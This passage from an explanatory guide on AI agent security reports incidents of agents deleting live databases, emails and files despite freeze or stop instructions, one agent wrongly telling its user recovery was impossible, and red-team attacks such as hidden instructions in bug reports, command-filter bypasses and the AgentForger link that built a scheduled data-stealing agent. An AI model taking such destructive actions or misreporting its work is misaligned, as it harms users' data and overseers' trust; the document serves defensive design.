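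She could also keep the agent's tools but limit what they can reach. The limited operating-system account that would protect web-1's backups would help here too, provided it could not read the customer database or the files containing the database password. The agent could still clear old logs, and a visitor's instruction might cause it to delete the wrong one, but the copying command would fail.

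## 2025 and 2026: destructive operations without an attacker

An agent can destroy data without reading a hostile instruction or obeying the wrong person. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage that involved no attacker. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 65 in which companies lost data because an agent deleted it. Most people don't publicise their accidents, so these totals are a poor measure of how often this happens. Several people who lost data have described what they asked for and what the agent did. Most of them were using coding agents, which run commands in much the same way as a gateway's agent.

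### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had asked for a front end (the part of a program that people see) for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to "freeze" the code, and came back to find the data gone. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that he lost the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

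The agent was working in development, the copy of a project where programmers try out changes, but it could also change production, the live system with the real data. The freeze seems to have existed only as a message in the conversation, with nothing in Replit's software to enforce it. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, and Fortune reports that the company was also developing a planning-only mode that would not put live projects at risk.

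The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. In fact, Replit's rollback function worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The Stack explains that a rollback also undoes any edits and database changes made after the chosen point.

Lemkin blamed the tool for ignoring its orders, while Masad's fix implies that the cause was the missing separation. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation is poor evidence, because the agent wrote it after the event and had also been wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to check.

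### An instruction lost in a summary

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026, after weeks of using OpenClaw on a small test inbox, she asked it to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison reproduces. The agent could already change her mail through a command-line tool. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan.

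Yue blamed compaction, in which the gateway replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long for the model to read at once. Her test inbox was too small to trigger this, but her real inbox was large enough, and she said the summary left out her instruction to wait.

This explanation is plausible, but CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, cautions that nobody has independently confirmed it. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That seems to contradict the explanation, but her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the summary had left the instruction out.

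Dana could put a standing rule in one of the context files that OpenClaw sends with every prompt, where compaction would not remove it, but the model could still break the rule. She would be safer giving the agent an email login that can read messages but not delete or move them, because that limit doesn't depend on what the model has read. She would then have to delete the emails herself.

Yue could probably have recovered her emails. Archived emails stay in the account, and Gmail, which her agent was using, normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. She was lucky that the agent used the trash, because an agent with a shell can often delete data permanently just as easily.

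### Why "stop" can arrive too late

Yue noticed while the agent was still working and asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands, including one with a note about looping until everything old was gone. She ran to her Mac Mini and killed all the processes there.

Her screenshots show times only to the minute, so an invented example explains the delay better. Suppose Dana asks her agent to tidy the shop's mailbox, and it starts throwing away customers' orders. Each command moves 200 emails to the trash at five a second, and the model takes five seconds to choose the next command.

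| Time | What happens | Emails in the trash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent starts its first command | 0 |
| 15 s | Dana sends "stop" | 75 |
| 16 s | Her message reaches the gateway | 80 |
| 40 s | The first command ends; if the gateway steers, the model now reads "stop" | 200 |
| 45 s | If her message has to wait for its own turn, the second command starts | 200 |
| 175 s | The fourth and last command ends | 800 |
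| 180 s | The model reports that it has finished, and the gateway passes on "stop" | 800 |

In this example, steering, OpenClaw's current default, saves 600 emails, but only if the model reads the message and follows it. Yue's agent issued new commands after she objected. Her screenshots don't show whether her messages had not yet reached the model or the model received them and continued anyway.

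A stop control that works outside the model would act at 16 seconds. For this to work, fixed code has to recognise the stop order when it arrives and handle it before it joins the session's queue. OpenClaw's `/stop` command is meant for this, but none of the four messages in Yue's screenshots used it. Someone watching their email disappear is likely to type "stop" in plain words, so the gateway should recognise plain-language stop orders too.

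The control has to end the model's turn and also kill any command still running, along with any programs that command started, on whichever machine they are running. If the agent is working on web-1, the gateway has to send the stop order to web-1, and the node program there needs a way to stop the work on its own if the connection fails. The gateway should also cancel any remaining tool calls and hold back scheduled jobs, or the deletions may resume a minute later. Ordinary code should then report to Dana what it stopped, so she doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

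Yue's run to the Mac Mini achieved most of this because all the agent's processes were on that machine. It would not have helped if the agent had already sent a deletion request to another company's servers.

### Test systems that lead to live data

People often give agents more freedom on a test system because mistakes there should be harmless. In several cases, the agent treated live data as disposable or could reach the live system from the test system.

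*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) recounts a Reddit post by a developer whose personal website had a database on the hosting service Supabase. In July 2026 the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without asking. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, to compare the live structure with the project's records. For this comparison Prisma needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

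Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site. Prisma's maintainers acknowledge that it wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, so entering a real database's address in the shadow database field can erase that database. The documentation only warned users not to do this.

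People can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the user azarapersi reports running the same comparison with a live database's address and losing every table. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) says that Prisma 8 removes both the shadow database and the command for resetting a database. Removing them protects users better than a warning, because neither a person nor an agent can then use them.

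A test copy may also contain links to real files. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work only on copies. One test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", links that look like ordinary folders, which pointed to the live files. When the agent cleaned out the test folder, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The developer's original Reddit post is no longer available, so the details are hard to check. If they are right, the agent had a clear instruction to leave the originals alone but didn't account for the links when it cleaned up.

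OpenAI has acknowledged a similar confusion in its Codex agent. According to 24 Канал's *Будьте обрежені*, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July that the model sometimes tried to set up a temporary home folder and then deleted the user's real one. He said this was very rare and happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off automatic review.

### A token for domain names

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a more damaging loss. Its author, Jer Crane, founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

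The agent found the token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website addresses, but it also had permission to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The whole incident took nine seconds, so nobody would have had time to use a stop control.

Crane could find no backup less than three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says that Railway later recovered all the data.

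Crane says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment such as staging, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. However, Crane's complaint seems partly justified, because none of those types limits which operations a token allows. A token for the live system could presumably still have deleted its storage.

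Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation may be a rationalisation, but it fits the other evidence. A rule against destroying live data doesn't help much if the agent thinks it is deleting something else.

An agent can end up using a powerful login without looking for one. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces another loss to a settings file in the agent's working folder, which automatically supplied the live database's address and login. Even if Dana removed a production password from her instructions, the agent's commands could still pick it up from a file like this.

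### Operator error or unsafe design?

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether to blame people or an AI agent for an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The newspaper's sources said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. Reuters repeats the newspaper's claim that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption.

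Amazon called this inaccurate. It said that user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, briefly interrupted one cost-tracking tool in one region, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

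In its statement, Amazon does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, so both accounts could be partly true. The access controls allowed the deletion, and the agent may have chosen it. Amazon is right that excess permissions are dangerous no matter who has them, but they may be riskier with an agent, because an engineer asked to make a small change would probably hesitate before deleting a working system.

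The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon said the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". According to a later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Something may therefore have gone wrong elsewhere in the company, but there is too little evidence to count it as another case.

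The case for operator error is strongest with the Supabase database, whose developer deliberately gave an agent unrestricted access to live data. It is weaker with PocketOS, because Crane had no obvious reason to expect that a token for website addresses could be used to delete a database. He was still responsible for checking his backups, and Railway's documentation did say that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Lemkin had even less control, because Replit supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them.

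Blaming the operator also does little to prevent further accidents. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue that models will sometimes misunderstand a task and that people often notice only after the damage is permanent. Software makers can't expect every user to foresee those misunderstandings. Replit, Railway and Prisma all changed their products after these losses, and none of the changes described above depends on the model behaving better.

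### Getting the data back

Separate credentials for production are the best protection when an agent doesn't need the live system. If the login it uses for testing can't change live data, a wrong address or a bad guess produces an error message instead of data loss. This would have protected Lemkin's contacts and probably PocketOS's bookings. Separate credentials help less with Dana's original problem, because the full disk is on the live server and the agent has to delete something there.

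According to РИАМО, Cyera estimates that asking a person before each irreversible action would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents in its study. Cyera seems to assume that people would have refused, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Crane suggests making someone type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can also type the name, so the confirmation needs to go through a channel the agent can't use.

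An operator can sometimes replace deletion with a reversible action. Yue's agent mostly moved emails, which made recovery much easier. Dana's agent could move old logs to a trash folder, but if that folder is on the same disk, the move frees no space. She would have to move them to another machine and delete them there later.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Before April's loss, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but deleted them immediately when a program sent the request directly. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told a customer that such deletions were permanent. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, that the 48-hour delay now applies to both routes.

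The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could misread the list in the same way and look for a more forceful method. The delay protects only against deletion of the volume itself. It would not have saved azarapersi's Railway database, because Prisma emptied the tables but left the volume in place.

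Independent backups cover more of these cases, but only if the agent can't delete them too. Crane says Railway kept his backups in the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway also keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Those copies may explain the eventual recovery, but a customer can't rely on a copy they don't know about or can't restore themselves. The developer in TechRadar's account had no copy on another machine, and the clean-up destroyed the project's stored history along with its files.

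Even a simple copy stored elsewhere can let users recover files that an agent deletes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes when he asked Claude to correct their page numbers. He recovered them from Dropbox.

Dana could have a third machine log in to web-1 every night, copy the shop's database and keep several weeks of copies. Web-1 should have no login for the third machine. If the agent then deleted everything on web-1, the backups would survive, and Dana would lose at most a day's orders, provided she had tested that the copies could be restored.

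## May to December 2026: company agents and whose permissions they use

Suppose Dana's shop grows to thirty staff, and she moves her agent into the company's Slack so that everyone can use it. Femi, a junior employee, notices that the checkout page is slow and asks the agent to restart the payment service on web-1. The agent can do that, but Dana never gave Femi a login on web-1, because a restart during a sale would cut off every customer who is paying.

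### One restart under two sets of permissions

Many companies give an agent a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. In this setup, the Slack adapter confirms that the message came from Femi and that he may use the agent. The model chooses a restart command, and the gateway sends it to web-1 under the agent's service account. Web-1 confirms that the account may restart the payment service, then restarts it.

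No part of the system compared the restart with Femi's own permissions, even though every check worked and nobody forged anything. Web-1's log records only the agent's account, so Dana has to search the gateway's history to find out who asked for the restart.

The agent has become a confused deputy, using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. This can happen even if Femi honestly thinks he is helping, because the agent has no reliable information about what he is allowed to do on web-1.

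Dana could write in the agent's instructions that only senior staff may order restarts, but the model would then have to enforce the rule. HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, argues that a model can't control access once untrusted text has entered its context, because that text may change its decision. For example, Femi might get a restart just by saying in the request that Dana had already agreed.

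The agent could instead act with the requester's permissions. Femi would link his accounts to the agent, and the gateway would present his credentials to each system. He has no account on web-1, so web-1 would reject the restart regardless of the model's output. For successful requests, the server would log the requester's name.

This arrangement also has drawbacks. The gateway has to store or borrow credentials for thirty people, which makes it more valuable to a thief. When a job runs at 3 am, no requester is present. And when Dana asks for something, the agent can do everything she can, so it could use her permissions to follow an instruction hidden in a log.

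A stricter rule requires both the agent and the requester to have permission. If *A* is the set of actions the agent's account may take and *R* is the set the requester may take, a shared account allows everything in *A* and delegated permissions allow everything in *R*. The strict rule allows only *A* ∩ *R*, the actions in both sets. Femi's restart is in *A* but not in *R*, so it fails. Dana may delete the backups, but if she has kept that action out of *A*, the agent can't do it even for her.

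Companies often want junior staff to use a bot for small jobs they couldn't safely do by hand, and the strict rule blocks this too. GitHub's Hubot allowed it through fixed commands. Dana could write a restart command that first checks whether anyone is paying, and let Femi use only that command. She would then have chosen to lend him the power to restart the service, which nobody did when he got it through the shared account.

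### Microsoft's mixture of the two

Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, which uses both kinds of permission to investigate and repair faults in systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft, the agent uses its own identity if that identity has the necessary permission. If not, it can ask to borrow a user's permissions for the action, but only administrators can lend theirs.

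Microsoft's *User roles* describes three roles. A reader can view the agent's conversations and logs, a standard user can also chat and request actions, and an administrator can approve those actions. As a standard user, Femi could ask for the restart but not authorise it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example workflow in which the agent drafts a repair but can't carry it out until a manager with the administrator role approves it.

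That approval protects the payment service. The agent checks its own permissions first, so it may never need to check those of the person who asked. A separate setting determines whether it asks for approval before acting in a given type of incident or scheduled task. If a company gives the agent permission to restart services and lets it act without asking, the payment service loses that protection. An administrator also can't remove the agent's permissions one at a time, only its access to a whole group of resources. Microsoft is stricter in Microsoft Graph, its interface to customers' accounts, mail and files, where it blocks agent identities from some high-risk permissions.

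Microsoft has disclosed two serious flaws in Azure SRE Agent. It attributes one to improper authentication in the agent's gateway, in its 2 April entry in MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). An outsider could obtain information over the network without logging in. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed the entry the next day, it knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

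The August flaw is closer to Femi's case. According to Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's entry, the product lacked an authorisation check, so someone with limited access could gain more. The flaw scores 9.9. According to both entries, Microsoft has issued a fix, but neither explains how the flaw worked, so the August flaw may have been a confused deputy or a simpler omission.

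### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on two proprietary agent products and found weaknesses in both much like those in open-source agents. These results give companies reason to doubt that a commercial product with formal security reviews will be more secure than OpenClaw, which grew quickly in public.

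One was the assistant for GitHub bug reports whose builders treated a developer's request as consent to anything the agent then did. Anyone who could open a report could supply text to the assistant, but only someone with control of the repository could start it. It ran in its maker's cloud. Once the testers' hidden instructions had started a program there, the testers could also reach storage that held copies of other subscribers' code. The assistant's access therefore let outsiders reach code they had no right to read.

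The builders had tried to restrict the assistant's terminal commands to a list of permitted programs, based on what it often used in benchmark tests, and had banned some dangerous options. But a few permitted programs could start other programs through little-known features, as `sort` could in OpenClaw. The filter also didn't check a line against its list of forbidden commands once the line had matched the permitted list.

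Attackers could also refine a hidden instruction in their own private project before trying it on someone else's. Anyone could install the assistant, and it posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed.

The other product let customers build chatbots from ready-made tools, including one that ran Python programs on the makers' machines. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified it as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run their own code without involving the model. The makers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before putting a chatbot into service, but those safeguards would not protect the makers' own machines. The container had unrestricted internet access and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files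 from one session could also remain in a later one, where another customer might find them.

The GitHub assistant's developers had also relied on their company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service. Femi's restart would be just as hard to spot, since restarting services is part of the agent's normal work.

Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had the GitHub assistant's code and a diagram of its infrastructure, which sped up their work. They believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experimenting. The failures of user consent, command filters and container isolation are the most likely to appear in other products, because they depend least on one product's code.

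For OpenClaw itself, the team only reviewed the design and code as of February 2026, which is weaker evidence than a penetration test. They noticed a difficulty that grows with the number of users. Operators can set rules for the whole gateway, an agent, a session or a tool, and the order of precedence is complicated. An operator can easily write a policy that passes OpenClaw's security audit command but doesn't do what they intended.

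Eykholt and colleagues recommend allowing or blocking each tool call based on its context, including who asked, who owns the data, how sensitive it is and which tool the agent wants to use. They consider roles insufficient on their own because untrusted text can influence what an agent does. For example, Dana's role might allow restarts, but a gateway that checks context could still block a restart requested after the agent read a stranger's email.

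### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

Using the requester's permissions protects a company only if the request came from that person. Researchers at Zenity Labs, part of the security firm Zenity, found a case in OpenAI's Workspace Agents where the request might come from someone else. Employees create these agents in ChatGPT by describing what they want, and the agents can use services such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Google Drive.

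A link to the page where employees build agents could include an agent's description. If a logged-in employee opened the link, the page immediately submitted the description as though the employee had typed it. In Zenity's demonstration, one click created an agent with access to the apps the employee had already connected. The builder then turned off approval for actions in Outlook, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked for emailed instructions from the attacker, carried them out and sent back the results. It would have kept running after the employee closed the page.

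Zenity named the flaw AgentForger and describes it as a form of cross-site request forgery, an old type of web attack in which a link or page makes someone's browser send a request they didn't intend. The browser is the confused deputy because it sends the attacker's request with the victim's login. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the forged agent took on the employee's identity and existing app permissions. The employee's login was genuine, unlike in the ServiceNow case, where an outsider posed as an employee.

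Two design decisions made the attack possible. The page acted on text from a link without asking the employee to confirm it, and the same plain-language text could change the approval settings. A confirmation step would stop the link from working on its own. But if instructions can still turn off approvals, an attacker who finds another way to get text into the builder can turn them off. OpenClaw had a similar problem in April, when the developers had forgotten to protect some settings and a misled model could change them.

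Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. In its 23 July announcement, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), Zenity claimed that any organisation using Workspace Agents had been exposed. The attack worked only if the employee was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents, had at least one app connected and opened the link. Those conditions aren't demanding in a company that has bought the product for its staff.

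### The September audit of OpenClaw

In September OpenClaw's maintainers published a summary of an audit by Trail of Bits, the firm that had tested Claude Code's handling of terminal text in 2025. The audit was part of a programme Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to find flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. It also warns that AI models produce plausible false findings that maintainers must separate from real ones.

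The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help search OpenClaw for flaws. Trail of Bits' engineers reviewed the results and confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written digest of the maintainers' summary. Two were high-severity, 16 medium and six low; none was critical. The maintainers have fixed all the actionable ones in version 2026.8.1 and in the long-term support release, 2026.7.33.

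The absence of critical flaws is encouraging after the spring's critical advisories, but the auditors may have missed some, and severity also depends on what counts as a flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers once counted 109 reports rated critical and had closed 95 of them as invalid. Some of those reports complained only that the agent runs commands. If running commands doesn't count as a flaw, Femi's restart would probably not appear in an audit either.

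ClawBeat describes the recurring causes only in general terms, so the examples here are invented.

Permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next. Suppose Dana lets Femi read orders but not change them, and he asks the agent for a report on late deliveries. The agent gives part of the job to a helper agent. If the gateway passes on the task without Femi's limits, the helper starts with broader permissions and could change the orders. The February flaw in `/approve` worked similarly. A safer gateway would attach the requester's identity and limits to the task at the start and refuse any step that arrived without them.

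Other flaws arose because the software had several internal names for the same thing. Staff might call the payment service `payments` while web-1's operating system lists it as `shop-pay`. If Dana forbids the agent to restart `payments` and the gateway compares only the names, a request to restart `shop-pay` gets through. The usual fix is to convert every name to one permanent identifier, then use that identifier for both the check and the action.

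The auditors also found cases where the software checked one object and then acted on another, as in OpenShell's file flaws. One way to prevent such mistakes is to base the check on something the caller can't alter. Another flaw in Cyera's May report let a program declare that it was acting for the owner. The Hacker News reports that OpenClaw fixed this by issuing separate tokens to owners and non-owners and determining the caller's status from the token alone.

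### Access that ends during a task

The audit's remaining lesson is that an agent can continue a long task after the user who requested it has lost access. Suppose Femi asks the agent at 14:00 to reorganise the shop's product photos, which will take two hours. At 14:10 Dana discovers that somebody has stolen his Slack account, and she removes it from the allowlist. If the gateway checked his access only when the task began, the agent will keep working for the thief until 16:00.

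The gateway therefore has to recheck the requester's permissions as the work proceeds. It could look them up before every tool call, which takes little time compared with waiting for a model's answer. Dana's change would then block the next command, but not one that had already started. Under OpenClaw's default time limit, a command that began at 14:09 could run until 14:39 unless the gateway also killed it.

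If the command is moving photos, killing it halfway could leave the website pointing to files that are no longer there. Dana would accept that damage if a thief were in control. But if Femi had only moved to another department, Dana might let the command finish and take over the rest of the task herself. A gateway could offer both choices, as long as it blocks all further commands by default.

The check also has to cover work that Femi's request started elsewhere, such as helper agents, queued messages and scheduled jobs like the one in Zenity's demonstration. When someone leaves a company, its administrators need to close that person's account and also find the agents and schedules the person created.

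### Operator roles and separate gateways

OpenClaw's named operator roles limit what each teammate's connection can do. But if Femi's role lets him message an agent that can restart the payment service, he can still ask the agent to restart it.

The maintainers advise running an isolated gateway for each tenant (a person or organisation whose data and powers the operator has to keep apart from others'), in line with their rule of one trust boundary per gateway. Dana could do the same inside her company. She and the senior staff would use a gateway whose account on web-1 may restart services. Everyone else would use a second gateway, preferably on another machine, whose account can only read whether the services are running. When Femi asked for his Friday restart, the agent might try it, but web-1 would reject the command.

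This works even if the model believes that Femi is Dana, and someone who took over the staff gateway would gain little power over web-1. However, Dana has to update two gateways and look after two sets of credentials. The agents also can't share a history, so she may have to explain the same problem twice.

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, makes it easier for several people to share one agent. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written digest of an article in The Register, describes shared cloud sessions in which they work with the same agent and its history. That suits a team whose members trust each other fully, but an operator may also be tempted to invite less trusted people, who would get access to the same conversation and possibly the same tools. According to the digest, the release also adds a sandbox for untrusted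 code, which is off by default, and a store for passwords and keys that doesn't encrypt them on disk.

### Banning agents at work or managing them

AISLE, which has reported many flaws in OpenClaw, describes developers giving the software shell access and the keys to their infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reported in February that undocumented use inside companies was a major concern. An employee can install OpenClaw in an afternoon and connect it to a work account without telling anyone.

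One argument for a ban is that an employee who connects a private agent to a company's systems in effect decides who else may reach them, usually without the authority to do so. The security staff can't update a gateway they don't know about, or revoke its access when the employee leaves. A ban is also easy to explain and doesn't require thirty people to understand trust boundaries. For a hospital or a payments company, one bad command might cost more than the agent could save.

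Eykholt and colleagues give this view some support by concluding that agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to secure. But they propose giving developers ready-made protection, such as hardened sandboxes added with a simple request, so that developers don't have to become security experts.

The case for managed use is that banning OpenClaw by name doesn't remove the danger. IBM's testers broke into two commercial products, and Workspace Agents and Azure SRE Agent, both sold to companies, also had flaws. An employee who finds a banned agent useful may also move it to a phone or home computer, where the company has no logs and no way to stop it. A company that provides an agent itself can choose which accounts the agent uses, install updates, keep records and name someone responsible for turning it off.

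Managed use is the better policy where a company can enforce limits outside the agent, through restricted accounts on the systems the agent reaches. A company that can't do this could reasonably ban agents from connecting to live systems and still let staff use them on test copies that hold no real data or live credentials. A small company like Dana's may not have time to maintain two gateways, so it could start with a single agent that reads web-1's status and drafts a restart command, which Dana checks and runs herself.
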